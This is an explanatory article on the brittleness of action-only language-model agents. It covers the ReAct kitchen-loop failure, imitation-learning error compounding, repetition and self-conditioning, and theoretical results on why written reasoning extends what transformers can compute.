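# Why AI agents that act without explicit reasoning are brittle, and how reasoning was added to acting

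## What an action-only agent does, and an example of its failure

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over several steps, observing its surroundings, acting, and observing the result before acting again. Many of the agents that researchers built up to about 2022 were action-only, meaning that they went straight from what they had observed to the next action and wrote nothing in between. They often did well on tasks close to their examples but tended to fail when an object was missing, a step had no effect, or the plan had to change. Much of the later work on language-model agents added written reasoning before or after an action and studied when it helps.

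### A failed attempt at a kitchen task

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a transcript of one such failure. The agent, a large language model, plays a text-only household game in which its task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The game describes a kitchen with cabinets, drawers, three countertops, a fridge and a sink. The agent issues one command at a time, and the game returns a line or two of text after each.

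The agent goes to countertop 1, which has no knife, and then to countertop 2, where it picks up knife 1. Four more commands would finish the task: go to the sink, clean the knife, go to a countertop, and put the knife down. Instead, the agent returns to countertop 1 and tries to clean the knife with the sink from there. The game responds, "Nothing happens." The agent then repeats the same six commands over and over.

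| Command in the cycle | Result | What explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop 1 | A lettuce, a mug, a peppershaker and a spoon | The sink is somewhere else |
| Clean knife 1 with the sink | "Nothing happens." | The agent is not at the sink |
| Go to countertop 3 | A long list of objects, among them knife 2 | |
| Take knife 2 | "Nothing happens." | The agent already holds knife 1 |
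| Go to countertop 2 | The earlier list, now without knife 1 | The agent took knife 1 away |
| Take knife 1 from countertop 2 | "Nothing happens." | Knife 1 is in the agent's hand |

The agent completes this cycle three times and is two commands into a fourth when the printed record ends at command 23. By then the cleaning command has failed four times, and ten commands in all have had no effect. In *ReAct Prompting*, Yao (2023) released code for repeating the experiments with the language model GPT-3. This code ends an attempt after 49 steps, even if the agent has not solved the task.

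None of the failed commands changed anything in the kitchen, and the agent held knife 1 from its third command to its last. The same four commands would therefore still have solved the task at any point in the loop, but the agent never went to the sink.

To get out of the loop, the agent would have needed to notice that it had finished searching, since the game had confirmed that it picked up the knife, and that it had to go to the sink before cleaning it. Its prompt showed this order in a solved task, where the player takes a lettuce, goes to the sink and then cleans it. The agent would also have needed to treat "Nothing happens." as a sign that some condition was unmet, and work out which.

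This last part is hard because the game uses the same message for every cause. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the game, assigned the message both to failed actions and to actions that change nothing. Later projects listed the conditions that produce it. According to the rules in *WALL-E* (2024), cleaning fails if the object is not in the agent's hand, the tool is not reachable, or the agent is not standing at the tool. Only the last of these applied to the knife. In *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), taking an object fails if the object is absent, the agent's hand is full, or the agent is in the wrong location. *AutoManual* (2024) records an agent that tried to take a second statue while carrying one and got the same message. The game has an inventory command that returns what the agent is carrying, and using it once would have explained both failed attempts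 to take a knife. The printed example for cleaning tasks does not contain that command, and the agent never tried it.

More recent agents get the same message, even when they write down their reasons for acting. In a failure case from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that needs a clean cloth picks up a hand towel. After that, every attempt to take something else returns "Nothing happens.", even though the cloth is in plain view on the countertop. So the failure in the knife run is partly due to the game, which reports that a command failed but not why.

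Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to the missing reasoning. They think a written note would have established that the agent had the knife and needed to go to the sink next. An agent that wrote such notes solved the same game, although one game picked for an appendix proves little by itself. The action-only agent still solved 45% of the 134 test games with the best of its six prompts.

### The parts of an agent

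An action is anything the agent does that the environment responds to, here a typed command. An observation is what the environment returns after an action. The context is everything the agent sees when it chooses its next step, which consists of the task description and all actions and observations so far. A policy is the rule or model that turns a context into an action. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and observations from one attempt at a task, such as the 23 commands above with their results.

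Yao and colleagues write the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, the probability of choosing action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the context $c_t$, where

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. In the knife run, $o_1$ is the description of the kitchen together with the task, and $a_1$ is the command to go to countertop 1. The first cleaning command is $a_5$, so $c_5$ is the context in which the agent made its mistake. That context already confirmed that the agent had picked up the knife, and its most recent entries showed that the agent was at countertop 1. The agent therefore had the facts it needed, but the policy gave the highest probability to the wrong command. Yao and colleagues say the difficulty lies in the step from $c_t$ to $a_t$, which can be "highly implicit" and take a lot of computation.

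An action-only agent writes no reasoning. Its language model still passes the context through all of its layers for every piece of text it produces, and some of that computation may well represent where the knife is. But the agent writes none of this into the context, where the next step could use it. Reasoning that an agent writes for itself is called a thought, and it changes the context but not the environment.

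### Four kinds of action-only agent

Shridhar and colleagues built BUTLER alongside the household game. At each step, its network takes in the goal, the first observation and a few recent ones, and produces a command word by word. It also carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as a memory. The network learned from an expert, a hand-written program that split a task such as heating an egg into subgoals (find the egg, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on) and worked through them in order. The training data held only the command that the expert would give in each situation, so the network had to reproduce the expert's well-organised behaviour without seeing the subgoals behind it.

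BUTLER solved 37% of the games set in rooms that were new to it, and its designers ran into the same problem as in the knife run. A failed action gives no useful feedback, so a network that always picks its most probable command tends to pick the same wrong one again. The designers had the program generate several alternative commands after a failure and try the top five in order until one took effect. Without this procedure, the success rate fell to 22%. It is only a workaround, because a command can take effect without being useful, as going to countertop 3 did every time in the knife run.

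In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a much larger model, GPT-3, to answer questions using a text-only browser, with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages. They began with behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. They collected about 6,000 human demonstrations for training and validation. They then trained a second model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers to score new answers.

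WebGPT could not write out its reasoning while browsing, because the system counted any text other than a valid command as an invalid action, which used up a step. Each step began with a fresh context, so the agent's only memory of what it had done was a written summary of the current state. Still, people preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, so selection accounts for some of this result.

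In robotics, language models proposed or ranked skills that the robot already had. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model predicted suitable next actions, and a second model re-ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings.

The knife agent belongs to the fourth kind, a language model that gets no training for the task and only sees a few solved tasks, called in-context examples, in its prompt. Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each type of household task, they wrote up three solved games, including the thoughts a person might have along the way, and put two of them in each prompt. They made the action-only version by deleting the thoughts. This isolates the effect of written reasoning well, since both agents saw the same games and the same moves. However, the action-only cleaning example printed in the paper's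 appendix still contains one thought, after the player has washed the lettuce. The corresponding example in Yao's released code has none.

Robot builders had argued over a related choice decades earlier. Deliberative robots such as Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed from the late 1960s, built an internal model of the room, computed a plan from it and then carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks of MIT objected in the 1980s that this was slow and that plans failed when the model was wrong, as it often was. His 1986 subsumption architecture had no central model. It stacked simple behaviours that each linked sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it off to explore. Higher layers could override the signals of lower ones. A reactive robot responds quickly, and it cannot act on an out-of-date map because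 it relies on what it currently senses. Later hybrid designs combined the two approaches, often in three layers, with fast reactive control at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and a layer in between that selected which behaviours to run. An action-only language agent is not purely reactive, since its context records the past. But the case for reacting assumes that the agent can observe what matters, and in the household game the view of a countertop does not include what the agent is holding.

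### The four test environments

The household game is ALFWorld. Shridhar and colleagues derived it from a three-dimensional simulator, so each text game has a counterpart with images and robot movements. There are six types of task: putting an object somewhere; examining it under a lamp; cleaning, heating or cooling it before putting it somewhere; and finding and placing two objects of the same kind. The standard test consists of 134 games in rooms that do not occur in the 3,553 training games. The agent gets no credit unless it reaches the goal within 49 steps, though a game can have more than 50 locations and take even an expert more than 50 steps. In the released code, writing a thought also uses one step.

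WebShop is a simulated online shop. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers. The agent can type a search query or choose a button on the page, such as a product, a colour or "Buy". Buying ends the attempt and produces a reward $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_A + m_O + p}{n_A + n_O + 1}$$

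The instruction specifies $n_A$ attributes and $n_O$ options, and the purchase matches $m_A$ and $m_O$ of them. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for buying the wrong type of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. One instruction is for black-and-blue sneakers that are suitable for rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. These are four conditions, made up of two attributes, one option and a price limit. An agent that buys the right shoe at the right price but does not select the colour gets 3/4.

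The score is the average reward multiplied by 100. The success rate is the share of instructions with a reward of exactly 1, so the forgotten colour counts as a failure. Even the seven best of thirteen trained workers succeeded on only 59.6% of instructions. An action-only agent made a larger error in a run from the ReAct appendix. It was instructed to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than 50 dollars. It clicked on the first search result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps at 85 dollars, and bought it without selecting any option. The reward was 0.125.

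The other two environments test the use of an encyclopedia. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks for the earlier band of a musician who died shortly before his rock band, Mother Love Bone, was due to release its album "Apple". The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and an article on another album shows that Wood had sung in Malfunkshun. In the ReAct experiments, the agent received only the question and three commands: search for an article, which returned its first five sentences, look up a string within the article, and finish with an answer. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one, which is sometimes too strict. One model answered "Psych", the correct television series, but was marked wrong because the stored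 answer was a whole sentence about the series.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 claims made by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. A system must label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In the original scoring, a verdict of supported or refuted counted only if the system also returned the right evidence. The paper's best system scored 31.87% with this requirement and 50.91% without it. The ReAct experiments scored only the label, so their FEVER results should be compared with the 50.91% figure. With three equally common labels, guessing gets about a third right.

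Both encyclopedia tasks also allow a comparison with a model that reasons but does not act. This model uses chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer or action. Without commands to access Wikipedia, it has to rely on what it remembers from training. Both approaches mislabelled a FEVER claim that dates the American film "Reign Over Me" to 2010, while the Wikipedia article gives 2007. The chain-of-thought model wrote a question about whether the film was made in 2010, answered yes and labelled the claim as supported. The action-only agent searched for the film's article and then gave the same label.

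## How one wrong action leads to more

The loop in the kitchen began with one wrong command, which stayed in the context the agent used to choose every later command. Imitation learning researchers had already seen the same problem in robots and game-playing programs. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, and because experts rarely make mistakes, the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. The policy can match the expert on almost every recorded step and still have learned little about how to continue after its first mistake.

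### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose that a policy differs from the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. The task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

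$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the policy has $T$ chances to make an error, and the other because each error can cause errors at all the steps after it. Once the policy leaves the expert's path, its error rate on that path no longer predicts how often it will err, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument for a policy with the same error rate at every step. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, that is, after $t-1$ correct steps. It costs that step and all later ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is the sum

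$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1),$$

which is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. For an error rate of 1%, the numbers come out as follows.

| Error rate of 0.01 per step | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra cost if each error costs one step | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected extra cost if the first error spoils all later steps | 10.9 | 37.2 |
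| Upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 25 | 100 |
| Chance of making no error at all | 61% | 37% |

The bound for 50 steps is more than twice the 10.9 because it also covers policies whose errors come early. A policy with an average error rate of 0.01 over 50 steps could have a 50% chance of an error at the first step and make no errors after that. Half of its attempts would then go wrong immediately and lose all 50 steps, for an average loss of 25 steps. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example with this loss, so the bound cannot be lowered without further assumptions.

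The 61% is $0.99^{50}$, the share of attempts with no errors. It looks much less alarming than a cost that grows with the square of the length, but the two measure different things. The other 39% of attempts may also succeed if the policy always recovers from its errors, but if it never recovers, they all fail, and most of them waste many steps.

### Expert corrections where the learner goes wrong

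A natural remedy is to collect training data in the situations that the learner actually reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the existing data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can choose some of the actions, because a poor policy would otherwise reach situations that a better one never will.

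With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available policy on the collected situations, including those that follow a mistake. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 2 and the error rate is again 0.01, the extra cost over a 50-step task is at most about one step, plus the constant. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of $T$.

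In the kitchen, an expert could have taken over at any point in the loop and still finished quickly, but a wrong purchase in WebShop is final.

In tests on a kart-racing video game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods, but it needs an expert to be available throughout training. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, still describes DAgger as a general but expensive remedy.

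For language-model agents, a stronger model can serve as the expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared numerical representations of trajectories and found that distribution shift got worse as an attempt went on. To address this, it has the student model begin a task and the expert model finish it, so that the training data show how the expert recovers from the student's situation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes the student and expert models turn by turn and trains the student on the expert's choices. This consistently improved software-engineering agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

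### Whether behaviour cloning has to pay this price

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic penalty is not inherent in behaviour cloning. They ask how many demonstrations a policy needs before its errors become rare enough, and do not dispute the arithmetic above, which takes the error rate as given.

Their proof is about whole trajectories rather than single steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree. The probability $\rho$ that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. An attempt without a disagreement loses no reward, and any other attempt loses at most $R$, the largest total reward that a task can give, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. This holds however badly the learner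 behaves after its first error. In the 50-step example, $\rho$ is 0.39 and the loss is at most about 20 steps, which is consistent with the 10.9 in the table.

What remains is to make $\rho$ small. Older analyses bounded the error per step and then multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard objective for language models, controls the error over the whole trajectory directly. Given $n$ expert trajectories and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the expected loss is at most

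$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length of the task enters only through $R$. If each step can earn one point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length. If the agent earns a single point for reaching the goal, as in the household game, the length drops out altogether. Under these conditions, methods that query the expert during training, DAgger included, offer no general improvement in how the loss depends on length.

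This result requires that the set of candidate policies contain the expert and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert sometimes varies its actions at random and every step earns reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. Longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but they did for closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert.

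The guarantee weakens when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, which is probably the more common case for agents. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that a learner could still avoid amplifying errors in principle, but that there is a limit to what any efficient algorithm can achieve. An expert also often acts on something the learner cannot see, and then even many demonstrations may teach the learner the wrong connection between what it sees and what the expert does.

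### How an agent's own past actions mislead it

Suppose a network learns to drive from recorded images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to show how a policy can mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better.

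They tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games by letting some policies see the previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. All policies had almost no error on expert recordings they had not trained on. Yet those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other policies but scored lower.

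They also cite another group's test of networks that learned to drive in a realistic video game. Only one of the two versions received the car's recent positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The version with more information predicted the expert's actions better but had almost twice as many collisions. A low error on recorded data therefore doesn't prove that a policy has learned why the expert acted.

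Copying the previous action is an especially easy way for a policy to predict the expert's next one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action gets every step right except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. Its error rate on a recording of 100 steps is 0.01, the same as in the worked example, but in a real car it would never drive off.

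Wen and colleagues expect such copying when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer its last action from recent observations. To test for it, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six simulated robots they used, the learned policies were more predictable than the expert. On the humanoid robot, the prediction error for the learned policy was nearly 40 times lower than for the expert. More predictable policies also tended to earn less reward, and some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started moving.

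A related problem arises when the expert knows something the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

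Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks box 1 at random. In all its data, opening box 1 went together with finding the prize there, so it predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The model has treated its own guess as if it were an informed expert's choice. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If $\theta$ is the box with the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation, the model updates its estimate by

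$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

whereas the correct update for an action that the model chose itself is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that an expert who knows $\theta$ would choose $a$. It carries information about $\theta$ only when the expert chose the action, not when the model guessed it. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action as an intervention, which has effects but is not evidence about what came before it.

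When box 1 turns out to contain the frog, the wrong formula gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never opened a box with a frog in it. A trained network would still produce some next action, but nothing in its data determines which. The correct formula puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. Seeing the frog was therefore enough to locate the prize, but the training data had no examples of how to use an observation like this after a mistake.

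An expert's command to clean a knife is likewise good evidence that the expert is at the sink. An agent that treats its own command as evidence of where it is may carry on as if it were at the sink too. But this can only partly explain the knife run, because the two formulas agree when the relevant facts are visible, and the context stated where the agent was.

### Why language models fall into repetition

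In the household game, a good player rarely gives the same command twice in a row, so copying the expert's last action would not have been a useful shortcut. But language models tend to repeat themselves for other reasons. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this tendency in ordinary text, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and measured how likely the model was to write it again.

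When a sentence had already appeared once, more than 90% of its words became more probable. For instance, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probability then rose almost steadily with each repetition until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words. The probability rose faster and higher for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. A model that always picks the most probable next word produces such sentences, so it is especially prone to repeating its own output.

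Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately (the rate in the Wikipedia text is 0.02%), so the model did not learn to do this by imitating them. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned a more general shortcut, which is to copy whatever came next the last time the same few words occurred. The shortcut is often useful, for example with names, but it has no built-in stopping point.

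An agent's context is full of earlier commands, so the same effect can keep a loop going, though here the context also records that the command failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, even with the failure in their context. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), which extends the work, reports that instructing the models not to repeat the call did not fix this, but replacing the failed call in the context with a description of the failure removed most of the effect. This suggests that the wording of the old command in the context can influence the model more than the message that it failed.

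### Models that make more errors after seeing their own

Errors can also spread without literal repetition. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total.

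Five of the seven models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, its share of error-free runs would not fall below half until turn 69. The models could easily look up numbers or add them in isolation, but they had trouble doing both while keeping track of the total, and their accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

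This decline could be due to the growing length of the context alone. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length does matter. But accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

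Length affected larger models much less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) later also found separate effects of length and of earlier errors in experiments on long texts.

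When the Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every answer in the history was wrong. The reason is less clear. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened their habit of continuing the text in the most likely way. The setup also deleted their thinking from earlier turns, and their new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have ignored the wrong answers.

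Two further tests support this interpretation. Models without thinking also improved when their context included only the most recent turns. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in the Gemma3 models when the history contained flawed reasoning. Asking models to check their previous total first did not remove it either. The Gemma3 models improved for a while and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

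Results on harder problems make it more doubtful that thinking fully prevents one error from leading to more. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20%. The new attempts tended to have errors with the same structure as the old ones, even when a model had feedback or had correctly recognised the earlier attempt as wrong.

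Ignoring the past is also a poor option for most agents. Unlike an error in a running total, an agent's mistake may have changed its physical surroundings. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this objection to the earlier experiments and finds that deleting an error from the record can do harm if its effects remain. If someone had deleted the first part of the knife run, the agent would have been holding a knife with no record of picking it up.

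It is uncertain how often self-conditioning ruins real agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that about 48% of those in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, seemed to resemble self-conditioning. They point out that such judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake for any of the reasons above.

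### What training can repair and what seems to need reasoning

Training alone can greatly reduce loops. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence over and over, penalising the model unless it made each repetition less likely than the last. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text. For agents, *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same observation. An 8-billion-parameter model had a loop rate of 57.3% on programming-based tasks. Penalising loops during reinforcement learning cut the rate to 15.0%, and training the model towards alternative actions it had proposed itself cut the rate to 6.1%.

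More data can also mostly fix a lack of experience in recovering from mistakes, provided the data come from the learner's own mistakes. More recordings of flawless performance are less useful, and they do little against a shortcut that works on all of them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a robot policy that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its input, and notes that "no amount of data removes" this solution. Fixing such a policy takes a different kind of evidence or a different training objective, and two methods do this without any written reasoning. De Haan and colleagues let the policy try out several hypotheses about what causes the expert's actions and kept the one that earned the most reward or best matched the expert's answers. Wen and colleagues trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless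 it helped to predict the next one.

The case for reasoning is stronger when the right action depends on several steps of computation. In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the total in a single reply. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 handled over 100, and GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, handled 2,176. A network could in theory learn to add numbers in one pass, so they also tested multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning.

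These comparisons show that a larger model cannot always replace intermediate reasoning steps. They do not fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, because the best results came from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In the kitchen, a penalty on repetition could have stopped the agent from repeating its cycle without leading it to the sink.

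## Working out the current situation in a single step

The right action often depends on facts that no single observation contains. An agent placing two objects of the same kind needs to know whether it has already placed the first, and an agent that saw an open door earlier needs to know whether anyone has closed it since. The knife agent had to combine what it was holding with where it was standing. An action-only agent has to infer such facts in the same computation that produces the action.

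### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed series of layers. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, every token's position gathers information from earlier positions and processes it. All positions can do this in parallel, but each can use only what the layer below has computed. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers. If each calculation in a chain needs the result of the one before, the whole chain must fit into those layers before the model produces its next token, however long the context is.

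Writing a token gets around this limit because the model then reads that token as new input at the first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that about $T$ written tokens are enough for any calculation that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can do. A logic gate computes one true-or-false value from one or two others. In their construction, the model writes the value of one gate per token, taking the gate's inputs from the question or from earlier tokens. To work out whether "$b$ and not $a$" is true, it first writes the value of "not $a$" and then combines that with $b$. A chain of a thousand gates therefore takes a thousand tokens but no extra layers.

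In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing different numbers of tokens. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
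| Proportional to $n$ | At least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs and may compute a majority vote. Such circuits can count, add and multiply. Writing a few tokens before answering adds little to what they can compute. Li and colleagues explain that a circuit can try every possible short sequence of tokens in parallel, since there are only about $n$ different sequences of $\log n$ binary digits.

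A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that moves from one state to another with each symbol it reads. A finite automaton can often keep track of a changing situation. Suppose five drawers contain five different objects, each event rearranges the contents in one of the 120 possible ways, and the task is to determine whether every object is back where it started after $n$ events. An agent that can write notes can record the new arrangement after every event, which takes a number of tokens proportional to $n$. An agent that answers immediately has to combine all the rearrangements within its fixed number of layers, which is probably impossible for long enough sequences.

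The "probably" is needed because the proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with $\log n$. The drawer problem is among the hardest in NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the assumption as widely believed but unproven. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed proving the lower bounds that would settle such questions as a central open problem.

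The results also depend on how one models a transformer. The TC⁰ limit holds if the number of bits per stored number grows with the logarithm of the input length. To show what written tokens make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal idealise the attention mechanism, so that each part of it either ignores a position or gives equal weight to all the positions it uses. They also slightly change how the network normalises its numbers. Both results concern what a network with ideal parameters could compute on inputs of any length. They don't show whether training finds those parameters, or at what length a particular model begins to fail.

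Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a version of the drawer problem. Models that wrote out their steps could solve the task, while accuracy without written steps was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. Writing out steps also worked better than training models to predict the same intermediate results without letting them read those results back as input, so the benefit went beyond the extra information the results provided during training.

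### An agent that has to keep track of locked files

To study the problem in an agent, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked, and is in either the /logs or the /archive folder. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It has eight turns and gives one command per turn.

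The first observation lists which files are locked. After commands 2, 4 and 6 in each episode, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next observation names the file but does not give its new state. The agent can use a turn to check a file, but it never needs to, because the full history stays in its context and determines the state of every lock.

In the following episode, Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning. Two of the files, alpha.log and the report, were already in the archive and needed no action. The last two columns show the true state of the other two files after each turn, including any toggle.

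| Turn | Command | Reply | Announced toggle | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | List of locks | | Locked | Locked |
| 1 | Go to /logs | Now in /logs | | Locked | Locked |
| 2 | List the files | beta.log, gamma.log | gamma.log | Locked | Unlocked |
| 3 | Check gamma.log | Unlocked | | Locked | Unlocked |
| 4 | Move gamma.log | Moved | beta.log | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| 5 | Check beta.log | Unlocked | | Unlocked | Unlocked |
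| 6 | Move beta.log | Moved | beta.log | Locked | Unlocked |
| 7 | Check beta.log | Locked | | Locked | Unlocked |
| 8 | Finish | | | Locked | Unlocked |

The starting list and the announcements are enough to fill in the last two columns. The file gamma.log starts locked, so its one toggle unlocks it. The file beta.log also starts locked, so its first toggle unlocks it and its second locks it again. The agent could have worked out the results of all three checks. It still completed the task, but checking instead of inferring took three of its eight turns.

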